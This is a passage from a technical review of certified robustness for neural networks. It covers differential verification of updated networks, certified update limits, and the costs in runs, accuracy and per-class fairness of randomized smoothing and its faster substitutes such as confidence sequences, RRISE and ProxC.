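Bounding each network's output separately gives a loose bound on their difference, as it does for two runs of one network. Suppose f(x) = 2.1x and f′(x) = 2x, with x between −1 and 1. Their separate ranges, −2.1 to 2.1 and −2 to 2, allow a difference of up to 4.1, although the true difference is never more than 0.1. ReluDiff bounds the differences between matching neurons. If the result is too loose, it splits the input region and repeats the analysis on each part. When Paulsen and colleagues compared a network with an exact copy of itself, ReluDiff proved them equivalent in under a second, while an existing verifier timed out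 after several hours.

On 49 networks whose weights had been cut from 32 bits to 16, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, and neither of the two other tools tested proved more than 413. Network size was still a problem. On the largest network, with 4,096 hidden neurons, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 cases in which every pixel could change by up to 3 grey levels out of 255.

*NeuroDiff*, by the same group, uses tighter bounds on the difference between two ReLUs. In a small example with rounded weights, analysing the networks separately bounded the output difference between −21.8 and 21.1. ReluDiff narrowed this to between −3.1 and 2.6, and NeuroDiff to between −1.65 and 1.18. In the paper's tests, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff.

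*Revisiting Differential Verification* found that tracking differences speeds up proofs of ε-equivalence but slows down proofs of Top-1 equivalence. It therefore proposes a weaker property, in which f′ must match f's class only where f's softmax confidence is at least δ. At δ = 0.9, f's top score exceeds every other score by at least ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, so the class stays the same if switching to f′ changes each of those gaps by less than 2.2. On networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider, the paper's tool proved 77 cases of this property, compared with 18 for a leading general-purpose verifier.

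This guarantee can cover much larger regions than the balls that smoothing certifies around individual images, but it excludes inputs on which f has low confidence. It also requires access to the weights of both networks, whereas the incremental method of Ugare and colleagues requires only the networks' outputs.

Deterministic verifiers can also reuse old proofs of robustness. A template is a set of values at an intermediate layer that a verifier has already proved lead to the required output. If a later query produces only values inside that set, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that earlier work used templates successfully on quantised networks too. They found that the benefit varies widely with the network and its training, and that templates can slow verification down. Their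 method, which decides whether and where to use templates, was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier one.

### Limiting what an update can do

The methods above check a new network after someone has made it. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies a region of weights in advance. Every network with weights in that region meets a chosen standard, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. If an update would take the weights outside the region, the method moves them to a nearby point inside it, regardless of the data or training algorithm used. The guarantee covers average performance over a distribution of inputs, so an update can satisfy it and still change the answer for a particular person.

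*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that an update stayed within a declared limit, such as a maximum total change in the weights, without revealing the weights. For GPT-2, an early language model, producing the proof took about 6 minutes and checking it took about 10 milliseconds. Bounding the resulting change in the outputs also requires a limit on how sensitive they are to the weights, and according to the paper, such a bound can be conservative.

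Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, attach a guarantee to each prediction. Their method keeps the original network in place and lets an update adjust its internal values. A checker then has to prove that, for every class c,

p_new(c) ≥ e^(−H) · p_old(c),

where the probabilities are softmax outputs and H is a limit chosen in advance. If the proof fails, the user gets the original network's answer. With H = 0.1, a class can lose at most about 10% of its probability. A class that had 0.60 keeps at least 0.54 and therefore stays on top, but one that had 0.55 could fall just below one half and lose to a rival. The guarantee compares the two versions on the input in hand, so it does not provide a radius within which the answer stays the same.

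## How many model runs and how much accuracy does a certificate cost?

A smoothing certificate requires running the base network many times for each input, and the smoothed classifier is usually less accurate than an ordinary network. The number of runs limits the certified radius to a certain multiple of the noise level σ, so certifying a larger radius requires either many more runs or more noise, which reduces accuracy.

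### The largest radius that n runs can certify

The best result CERTIFY can get is a unanimous vote, for which the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is α^(1/n). With n runs, the certified radius is therefore at most

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

This limit is visible in Cohen and colleagues' results, where certified accuracy falls gradually as the radius grows and then drops suddenly to zero.

The table gives the certified radius for different numbers of runs. The last column is for an input where the candidate gets exactly 90% of the votes.

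| Model runs | Unanimous, α = 0.001 | Unanimous, α = one in a billion | 90% of votes, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.89σ | 0.76σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.04σ | 1.11σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.87σ | 1.23σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.53σ | 1.26σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 4.10σ | 1.28σ |

If the top class gets 90% of the votes, the certified radius cannot exceed 1.28σ, and 10,000 runs are enough to certify 1.23σ. Using more runs mainly increases the radius for inputs on which the base network predicts the same class under almost all noise samples.

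The formula also gives the number of runs that a unanimous vote needs to certify a chosen radius R:

n ≈ ln(1/α) / (1 − Φ(R/σ)).

The denominator is the tail of the bell curve beyond R/σ, which shrinks very quickly as R grows. At α = 0.001, certifying a radius of σ takes 40 runs, 2σ takes 301, 3σ takes about 5,100, 4σ takes about 218,000 and 5σ takes about 24 million. Cohen and colleagues put the figure for 4σ at roughly 100,000, which is the same order of magnitude.

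### Why confidence is cheap

The failure probability α enters the formula only through its logarithm. Cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a billion triples ln(1/α), so certifying the same radius takes three times as many runs. With the number of runs fixed at 100,000, the largest certifiable radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.53σ.

Tripling the number of runs while keeping α at 0.001 raises the radius only from 3.81σ to 4.07σ. The same extra computation can therefore make the failure probability a million times smaller or the radius 7% larger.

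Higher confidence also reduces the radius only slightly when the vote is not unanimous. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, calculate the effect for 100,000 runs and σ = 1. Reducing the failure probability α from 0.001 to 0.0002 lowers the radius from 2.290 to 2.285 with a vote share of 0.99, and from 0.241 to 0.239 with a share of 0.6. Very small samples are an exception. With 100 runs, reducing α from 0.001 to one in a billion lowers the largest possible radius from 1.50σ to 0.89σ.

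### The cost of a relational claim

A claim about k inputs needs a separate vote at each input. Certifying that Ann and Ben both keep their decisions takes two sets of 100,000 runs, and a claim about 1,000 people takes 100 million runs.

By the union bound, each certificate also needs a failure probability of α/k, but this adds little to the cost. For 1,000 inputs and an overall α of 0.001, each certificate has to hold with a failure probability of one in a million. The largest radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and doubling the runs restores it. In general, keeping the same radius multiplies the runs per input by

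1 + ln k / ln(1/α),

so almost all the extra cost comes from the k separate votes.

The amount of computation depends on how many noisy inputs the network has to process, which can be much smaller than the number of statements in the claim. A segmentation network labels every pixel in one run, so SegCertify's certificates for two million pixels share the same few hundred runs. A lender who compares every pair among 1,000 applicants makes 499,500 comparisons but needs only 1,000 sets of runs, one per applicant. At the 215,000 runs per set calculated earlier, that is 215 million runs. Comparing two versions of a network requires running both, unless someone has stored the old version's answers, as Ugare and colleagues do.

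### Certifying in advance and answering users

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with a 50-layer network, and 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network on a single graphics card. They certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 500 ImageNet images. At 110 seconds each, those 500 would take about 15 hours for each noise level, and ImageNet's full validation set of 50,000 images would take 64 days.

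An engineer can do this work offline, once for each version of the network, to measure certified accuracy on test images. After that, each answer given to a user still takes many model runs, because the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, which answers by vote. Certificates for test images don't cover new inputs, so a user who needs a radius for their own input has to wait while CERTIFY runs on it.

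A user who needs only a prediction can use PREDICT. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, it took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 model runs, σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

| Runs per answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Increasing the number of runs from 100 to 10,000 reduced abstentions by 11 percentage points. Correct answers rose by 4 points and wrong answers by 7, because g is wrong on many of the images where the vote is close. For most users, 100 runs would therefore be a sensible choice, but every answer would still take 100 times the computation of an ordinary network.

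### Noise, radius and accuracy

Since 100,000 runs can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ, certifying a large radius in practice requires a large σ. The 2019 ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show how much this reduces accuracy. They are now mainly of historical interest, but later methods face the same trade-off. Each figure is the percentage of images that g classified correctly with a certified radius of at least the size shown. At radius 0, this is ordinary accuracy.

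| σ | Largest possible radius | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

With light noise, 49% of images had a certificate at radius 0.5, and ordinary accuracy was 67%. Certificates at radius 3.0 required heavy noise (σ = 1), and only 12% of images had one. The heavy noise also reduced ordinary accuracy to 44% and lowered certified accuracy at small radii, from 49% to 38% at radius 0.5.

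A summary table in the paper lists the 19% at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.5. This must be an error, because 100,000 runs at σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.91, and the paper's full results give the 19% under σ = 1.

Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change each of 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255, so all these radii are small compared with the changes a person could make to a photograph.

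### The best figures of 2025 and 2026

Most of the improvement since 2019 has come from denoised smoothing, in which a denoiser removes as much of the added noise as it can before an ordinary classifier labels the image. The theorem still applies, with the denoiser and classifier together as the base network. Carlini and colleagues published the leading version in 2022. Its denoiser is a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing noise from images.

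Sun and colleagues report ImageNet results for this method with α = 0.001 and 10,000 runs per image. They also test the earlier Multiscale method and their own Dual Randomised Smoothing, both of which choose between noise levels for each input.

| Method | σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser | 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
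| Multiscale | 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual Randomised Smoothing | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

At radius 1.0, certified accuracy has risen from 37% in 2019 to 52%. Smoothing still lowers accuracy substantially. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), the BEiT-large classifier is 88.6% accurate on ImageNet without smoothing. Sun and colleagues probably used the same classifier, in which case smoothing lowered its accuracy by 14 points at σ = 0.5 and 33 points at σ = 1.

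The newer networks are also much larger. The ImageNet system combines a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. On CIFAR-10, a similar but smaller system took 14 seconds for 10,000 runs on a 2022 graphics card. Cohen and colleagues did 100,000 runs in about the same time on an older card, so each run now takes roughly nine times as long.

Dual Randomised Smoothing addresses a weakness of using one noise level for every input. Some images keep a large majority under heavy noise and others lose it under light noise, so the σ that gives the largest radius varies from image to image. The method works as follows:

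1. A first smoothed classifier votes on which noise level to use for the input, from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.
2. CERTIFY finds a radius R₁ within which that choice stays the same.
3. A second smoothed classifier votes on the class using the chosen noise level, and CERTIFY finds a radius R₂ for its answer.
4. The certified radius is the smaller of R₁ and R₂.

Step 2 is necessary because the theorem compares vote shares under the same noise. If a small change to the input could switch the noise level, the bound on the second vote would no longer apply. Each certificate gets half of α, which adds little overhead.

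Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.58 seconds when a second network chose the noise level, compared with 14.07 seconds for ordinary smoothing, an overhead of 60%. The overhead is below 100% because the second network is smaller than the classifier. Training on ImageNet took about 5,900 GPU-hours, most of them spent finding the best noise level for each training image.

Sun and colleagues report that Dual Randomised Smoothing improves on Multiscale by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These are relative gains, equal to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At radius 2.0, Multiscale does better by 8.2 points. A fixed noise level σ of 0.5 beats Dual Randomised Smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, with fewer runs and no extra training. The method is therefore mainly useful to someone who doesn't know how large an attack to expect, since choosing σ for a known radius works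 better.

Other recent work tries to improve the denoised images or the classifier's response to them. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the cleaned image equals

x + σ × (true noise − estimated noise),

where both noises have a standard deviation of 1. Any error in estimating the noise thus has more effect as σ increases, which helps to explain why denoising doesn't remove the accuracy cost of heavy noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise whose errors confuse the classifier most and train the classifier on the results. They report the best certified accuracy so far on three datasets, including ImageNet.

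*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much larger gains. On CIFAR-10, it reports 81% certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, compared with 29% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. But the method uses a linear approximation of the network near the input to calculate how noise affects the output, so its figures are comparable with certificates based on counted votes only if the approximation error is bounded.

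### Small changes to every pixel

Many attacks change every pixel slightly, so a limit on the ℓ∞ distance describes them best. If no coordinate changes by more than R/√d, where d is the number of coordinates, the ℓ2 length of the change is at most R. A certified ℓ2 radius of R therefore gives an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, so this ℓ∞ radius is about 388 times smaller than the ℓ2 radius.

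| ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed change to every colour value, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.99 |
| 3.81 (the most that 100,000 runs can certify at σ = 1) | 2.5 |

The best method in the table above certifies an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 for about 35% of images. That radius is slightly too small to cover a change of one level in every colour value. Covering a change of 8 levels in every value would take a radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, that requires noise with σ = 3.2, more than three times the full range of a colour value.

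For Gaussian noise, the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a per-value bound larger than R/√d. If every value changes by slightly more than that, the ℓ2 length of the change exceeds R, the largest radius the vote shares can guarantee.

Other kinds of noise don't obviously help. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* lists the radii for several of them. One has a density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ) and a certified ℓ∞ radius of

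λ ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))),

which does not mention d. But for a fixed λ, the typical noise in each coordinate grows in proportion to d. If each colour value has noise with a standard deviation of 1, then λ is only about 0.00001. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius is 0.03 levels, far below the 2.5 levels for Gaussian noise. Giving each pixel its own Gaussian noise level does not remove the factor of √d either, and the smallest noise level then determines the radius.

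*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) cites three papers from 2020 that prove impossibility results about the trade-off between accuracy and certification. These results suggest that a better choice of noise will not remove the trade-off.

Higher resolution does not necessarily reduce the ℓ∞ radius. Doubling the number of pixels along each side doubles √d, but it can also double the ℓ2 radius, which leaves the ℓ∞ radius unchanged. Dimension also matters much less in many fairness problems. A form with eight numerical fields has √d = 2.8, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers a change of 0.35 in every field at once.

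### Some classes lose more than others

A smoothed classifier's average accuracy can hide large differences between classes. Mohapatra and colleagues trace these differences to the shapes of the base network's decision regions. Suppose f returns class 1 only inside a ball of radius r. Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d, so if that is much larger than r, most noisy copies land outside the ball, even when the input is at its centre. Class 1 then loses the vote everywhere and disappears from g. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that with c classes this must happen once

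σ > r√(c/d).

For two classes and r = 1, they calculate that the region actually disappears at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in fifty. Class 2 disappeared from g in the same way in the earlier one-dimensional example.

Regions that extend to infinity can shrink too. With two classes, such a region that fits inside a half-space keeps its size only if it is itself a half-space. The approval region of the loan model is a half-space, so smoothing leaves it unchanged. A narrower region, such as a cone, shrinks by a distance proportional to σ.

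Mohapatra and colleagues also argue that nothing in a class can be certified at σ of 0.708 or more if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the class's region lies within the space that the training images span. Cohen and colleagues could still certify many images at σ = 1 because training on noisy images teaches a network to recognise classes far outside the range of real images, which makes its class regions much larger than the theorem's condition allows.

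Smoothing severely reduces accuracy on some classes when the network was trained without noise. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy ranged from 78% on its worst class to 96% on its best. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed network scored 98% on its best class and 0% on more than three-quarters of the others.

Training with noise helps but leaves a large gap. The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 networks that Mohapatra and colleagues trained and smoothed with the same noise level. The fourth column gives the average radius with misclassified images counted as zero, and the fifth gives the average without them.

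| σ | Accuracy on worst class | Accuracy on best class | Average radius, all images | Average radius, correct images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 89% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42% | 82% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 21% | 73% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.00 | 5% | 53% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1% | 41% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The gap between the best and worst classes grows from 25 points at σ = 0.12 to 52 points at σ = 1. In one comparison, accuracy on cats fell from 67% to 22%, while accuracy on ships was still 68% at the higher noise level. The last column keeps rising because it averages only over correctly classified images, and under heavy noise those are only the easiest ones, which makes heavy noise look better than it is.

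Training on more noisy copies of each image did not solve the problem. At σ = 0.5, using 10 copies instead of one raised accuracy on the worst class from 46% to 51%, but using 50 lowered it to 0%. Mohapatra and colleagues suggest that noisy training enlarges compact classes to compensate for the shrinking, but can enlarge them so much that they crowd out the others. They recommend avoiding high noise levels and adapting the training noise to the shape of the data.

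These differences matter when smoothing is used for fairness, because a model can satisfy a fairness guarantee by refusing everyone. Suppose a council offers a grant to people who earn between £20,000 and £22,000, and smooths its eligibility model by adding noise to the income field. With σ = £1,000, an applicant who earns £21,000 gets 68% of the votes for approval and receives the grant. With σ = £2,000, the same applicant gets 38%, which is the highest share at any income. The smoothed model then treats similar people alike because it refuses everyone, including every eligible applicant.

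A stricter fairness requirement increases this risk. In Yeom and Fredrikson's method, reducing a feature's weight to a quarter of its value doubles the noise it needs. If approvals depend on a narrow range of that feature, the extra noise can eliminate those approvals.

Mohapatra and colleagues measured classes of images, so their results do not show how smoothing affects different groups of people. A group could lose out if smoothing shrinks the class for the outcome it needs, or if its members' data form a small cluster. Overall accuracy would not reveal this, so a lender or council would need to measure accuracy separately for each outcome and each group, at the noise level it intends to use.

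## How can the number of runs be cut, and what is given up?

CERTIFY runs the base network 100,000 times on every input, even when the first hundred votes make the answer obvious. Some methods stop sampling sooner and still keep the failure probability α for each input. They save the most runs when the user only needs to know about one chosen radius. Other methods replace the vote with a substitute that takes less computation. These can certify an input after a single run, but their guarantee holds only on average over inputs.

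### Stopping early at a chosen radius

If the user needs a certified radius of at least r, it is enough to show that p_A exceeds Φ(r/σ), which is 0.841 when r = σ. If the true value of p_A is 0.99, a hundred runs are usually enough to show this. An input needs many runs only if p_A is close to the threshold, because the number of runs grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between them.

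Computing the Clopper–Pearson bound after every run and stopping once it is high enough saves runs but breaks the guarantee, because each check, like each rerun of CERTIFY, is another chance to get a false certificate. Suppose that α = 0.05 and the candidate's true probability is exactly one half, so any certificate would be false. Five votes out of five are enough for a certificate, which happens with probability 0.031. Seven out of eight are also enough, and the probability of reaching that without having stopped earlier is 0.020. The total probability of a false certificate is therefore 0.051 after eight runs, and it reaches 0.063 after eleven. With no limit on the number of runs, a false certificate is certain, because the candidate's vote share eventually rises above one half by more than any fixed number of standard errors.

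Horváth and colleagues account for repeated testing by fixing the tests in advance. Voráček describes their method as trying to certify r with 100 runs, then with 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 if the earlier attempts fail. Each attempt has a failure probability of α/4, so by the union bound the total is at most α. With r = σ and α = 0.001, the first attempt needs at least 96 votes out of 100, whereas a single 100-run test using all of α would need 95. An input with p_A = 0.99 passes the first attempt 99.7% of the time. Voráček objects that splitting α evenly hurts the small samples most, and that the method always abstains on inputs very close to the threshold.

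Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, still find a radius for each input but vary the number of runs. They roughly estimate p_A from a small sample, then use the estimate to choose how many runs the main sample needs to keep the loss of radius within a chosen limit. They report certification more than three times as fast for a loss of at most 0.05 in radius. The method saves time because extra runs add little to the radius unless the vote is nearly unanimous. Voráček points out that the limit on the lost radius is only approximate. But a poor first estimate does not make the certificate false, provided that the final bound uses only votes from the main sample.

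### Confidence sequences

Voráček replaces the fixed stages with a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval for the class probability after every run. With probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals contain the true value. The user can therefore check the interval after any run and stop at any time, or continue if 100,000 runs are inconclusive.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to divide α among a series of checks. The checks come at runs 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because checking after every run would leave almost nothing for the later checks. The kth check gets a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), so the total never exceeds α, however long the sampling lasts. The 17th check, at run 131,072, still gets α/306. Between checks, the last interval stays valid, and it is not much wider than a new one would be because the number of runs has less than doubled.

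The other construction uses imaginary bets. For each possible value p of the class probability, a gambler starts with £1 and bets on one vote after another, at odds that would be fair if p were the true value. Each pound staked on the candidate class returns £1/p if the next vote goes to it, and each pound staked against it returns £1/(1 − p) if the vote goes elsewhere. If p is the true value, the gambler's expected fortune stays at £1, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the fortune ever reaches £1/α is at most α. The method therefore discards p as soon as the fortune reaches £1/α.

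After H votes for the candidate in t runs, the gambler stakes a fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) of the fortune on the candidate and the rest against it. The stakes do not depend on p, so one calculation covers every value:

fortune for p = Q / (p^H (1 − p)^(t−H)),

where Q is the product of the fractions that the gambler staked on the outcomes that occurred. The values of p that survive always form an interval.

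With α = 0.001 and a threshold of 0.841, a test that can stop at any time needs 55 unanimous votes to certify r = σ. Fixing the sample size in advance would cut that to 40, which is 15 fewer runs.

Voráček compared the methods on CIFAR-10 by the average number of runs each needed to decide whether an input can be certified at a given radius.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
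| Staged sampling (Horváth and colleagues) | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Confidence sequence, checks at doubling intervals | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Confidence sequence, betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

All three methods need far fewer than 100,000 runs, and betting needs the fewest. Running time fell by less than the number of runs did. At radius 1.25, betting took 0.17 seconds per input and staged sampling took 0.23.

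The user gives up detailed knowledge of the radius. Finding the class probability to within 0.01 took about 200,000 runs per input on the same network, with either kind of confidence sequence. That is around a hundred times as many as it took to decide whether the input passes at radius 1.25 or 2.

A relational claim can use any of these methods. Each certificate has its own failure probability, whatever the input, so the union bound applies as before. Dividing an overall α of 0.001 among 1,000 applicants raises the number of unanimous votes needed from 55 to 97. However, the claim can't be certified until the slowest input is finished, and one applicant close to the threshold may need more runs than all the others together. In segmentation the savings may be small, because all the pixels share the same runs and sampling has to continue until the result for every pixel is clear, unless the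 user accepts some abstentions.

### Predicting the vote with a second network

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a surrogate network to predict the class probabilities from the clean input in one pass. To make the training data, they run the base network on 10,000 noisy copies of each training image and record the share of votes for each class. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base network, and they retrain only its last layer to reproduce those shares.

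Park and colleagues train their surrogate with cross-entropy, a standard measure of error that is linear in the recorded shares, so random errors in the shares cancel out on average. An earlier surrogate by Bhardwaj and colleagues used a measure without this property. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Park and colleagues found that the earlier surrogate certified 17.8% of images with the correct label, compared with 33.9% for theirs.

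The surrogate may still overestimate a vote share, and a certificate based on its raw prediction could then be false. Park and colleagues correct for this once, before deployment, using M inputs that played no part in training:

1. For each input, record the surrogate's top class and its predicted share, q.
2. Run the base network on noisy copies of the input, and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the true probability of that class, with failure probability β.
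3. Subtract the lower bound from q to get the surrogate's apparent overestimate.
4. Sort the M overestimates from smallest to largest, and let δ be the one at position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up.

For a new input, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ), where q is the surrogate's prediction. With M = 999 and γ = 0.01, for example, δ is the 990th smallest overestimate. If δ = 0.05 and q = 0.97, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.92) ≈ 1.41σ.

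This works because the overestimate for a new input from the same population is equally likely to take any rank among the M + 1 overestimates, so the chance that it exceeds δ is at most γ. Adding the chance β that the Clopper–Pearson bound is wrong gives a total failure probability of at most β + γ. The new input needs no noisy runs, because the proof uses only the bound they would have produced.

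If the bound is valid and q − δ is above one half, the surrogate's class has a true probability above one half, so it must be the smoothed classifier's answer, and there is no need to assume that the two agree. But the same δ applies to every input, so no radius can exceed σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ). With δ = 0.05, this limit is 1.64σ, compared with 3.81σ for 100,000 unanimous votes.

### What kind of guarantee remains?

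RRISE provides a marginal guarantee, which limits the average rate of false certificates over future inputs. CERTIFY's guarantee is pointwise, so it limits the chance of a false certificate for each input, including the worst one an attacker could choose. A marginal rate of 5% allows a method to give false certificates to the same 5% of inputs every time. The surrogate can fail in this way because it is deterministic. CERTIFY gives a false certificate only when it draws unlucky noise, so running it again with fresh noise would usually expose the error.

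The guarantee also assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration inputs, and Park and colleagues warn that a change in the population may call for recalibration. The surrogate is an ordinary network, so an attacker might find a small change to an input that inflates the surrogate's prediction, and the altered input is no longer a random draw from the population. Even a true certificate at x means only that g gives the same answer throughout the ball. The user receives the surrogate's answer, which could still change.

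In the main tests, RRISE nearly matched smoothing with 10,000 runs. It correctly labelled and certified 70.3% of CIFAR-10 images at some positive radius, compared with 70.9% for smoothing. The largest gap across the four datasets was 0.84 percentage points. But Park and colleagues set the total failure probability at 0.25 for every method, 250 times the usual α.

This choice favours the surrogate. When 9,000 of 10,000 votes agree, reducing α from 0.25 to 0.001 only lowers the radius from 1.27σ to 1.23σ. With a similar reduction for the surrogate, δ must cover nearly all of its overestimates instead of about three-quarters. Park and colleagues also calibrated at total failure probabilities down to 0.01 and note that stricter calibration can shrink the radii.

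RRISE initially needs 10,000 runs for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 500 million in total. Compared with a method that uses 10,000 runs per query, it breaks even after about 50,000 queries. Park and colleagues also compare it with two adaptive methods, which averaged 5,883 and 7,281 runs per image, and report that it breaks even after about 210,000 and 180,000 queries. Their formula gives about 85,000 and 69,000 for those averages.

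One of these adaptive methods takes its idea from Voráček but does not use a confidence sequence. It checks the votes up to ten times, then computes an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound from the runs used so far, so its stated failure probability is not strictly valid. Both methods try to get close to the full radius. A user who only needs an answer at one radius might need about 2,000 runs, as in Voráček's tests, and RRISE would then take about 250,000 queries before it saved computation overall.

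### Conformal risk control

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes ProxC, another substitute for the vote that needs fewer runs. Its marginal guarantee also covers altered inputs. ProxC relies on conformal risk control, a general method for limiting how often a system makes a particular kind of mistake.

The system needs a setting λ that makes it more cautious as λ increases. At each setting, an input either leads to a mistake or does not, and raising λ never creates a new mistake. Given n calibration inputs, conformal risk control chooses the smallest λ for which

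(number of mistakes + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With n = 499 and α = 0.05, it allows at most 24 mistakes, so the chance of a mistake on the next input is at most 0.05.

To see why, suppose someone also knew the next input and chose λ so that at most a share α of all n + 1 inputs led to mistakes. If the inputs arrive in random order, the last one is no more likely than any other to be among the mistakes, so it leads to a mistake with probability at most α. The real procedure chooses λ without the last input, so it counts that input as a mistake in advance, which can only make the choice more cautious.

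The probability is taken over both the choice of calibration inputs and the next input, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a higher rate of false approvals. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, the rate averaged 2.80% across 500 random calibration sets of 500 images each, with a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points.

### How ProxC approves an input

ProxC gets its label from a majority vote over 50 noisy copies of the input. It then runs the base network on one more noisy copy and approves the label if the network's score for that label is above λ. A mistake means approving an input although a change of length at most r has flipped its label.

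Nobody can check every possible change to an input, so ProxC uses ordinary smoothing during calibration. It counts a mistake whenever it approves an input that smoothing failed to certify. This overcounts mistakes, because some of those inputs are robust. The calibration certificates also have a small chance of being wrong, which raises the overall limit from 5% to 5.1% in the experiments.

The calibration inputs are clean, but an attacker may have altered the input that arrives later. Approval is a yes-or-no property of a noisy copy, so the Lipschitz form limits the effect of the change. If ProxC approves a clean input with probability b, it approves the altered version with probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + r/σ). ProxC therefore calibrates to a stricter target,

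Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

With α = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, the target is 2.7% at r = 0.14 and 0.41% at r = 0.5. The attacker may know the network and the clean input, but must not know the noise in advance or control which clean inputs arrive.

The target falls quickly as r grows, and because of the "+ 1" in the formula, a low target needs many calibration inputs. At r = 0.75 the target is 0.08%, which requires about 1,200 inputs. The experiments used 200 to 500, so ProxC could not approve anything at that radius.

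The following results are for ImageNet with a 50-layer network, r = 0.14, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.05. The certified share includes images with the wrong label.

| Method | Guarantee | Certified share | Runs to certify | Runs including the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | pointwise | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | marginal | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC, with smoothing as a fallback | marginal | 72.35% | 779 | 829 |

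ProxC alone cuts the total number of runs by a factor of 39, because it still needs the 50 runs for the label. A variant, ProxC-A, takes the label and the approval from one noisy copy, so it needs only one run in total, but the label itself is random.

The fallback method runs the full certificate only when ProxC rejects an input. It certifies more images than smoothing because it accepts everything smoothing would certify, plus ProxC's false approvals. The difference, 72.35 − 70.06 = 2.29 percentage points, equals the false-approval rate reported for ProxC. Smoothing would have refused these additional images, so they are not evidence of greater robustness.

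The figure of 779 runs implies that ProxC rejected 39.9% of the images, but its approval rate of 56.11% implies 43.9%. At the higher rejection rate, the fallback would need about 857 runs, still less than half of 1,950. The saving shrinks as the radius grows. At r = 0.5, ProxC rejected 75% of images and the fallback needed 1,462 runs.

More computation during calibration can recover some of the lost certificates. For a larger image classifier with a diffusion denoiser, ProxC certified 37.5% of images at r = 0.5, compared with 68.4% for smoothing. A version of ProxC that used 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image certified 49.8% at r = 0.5 and 38.9% at r = 0.75. This version still needs only one run to certify a new input.

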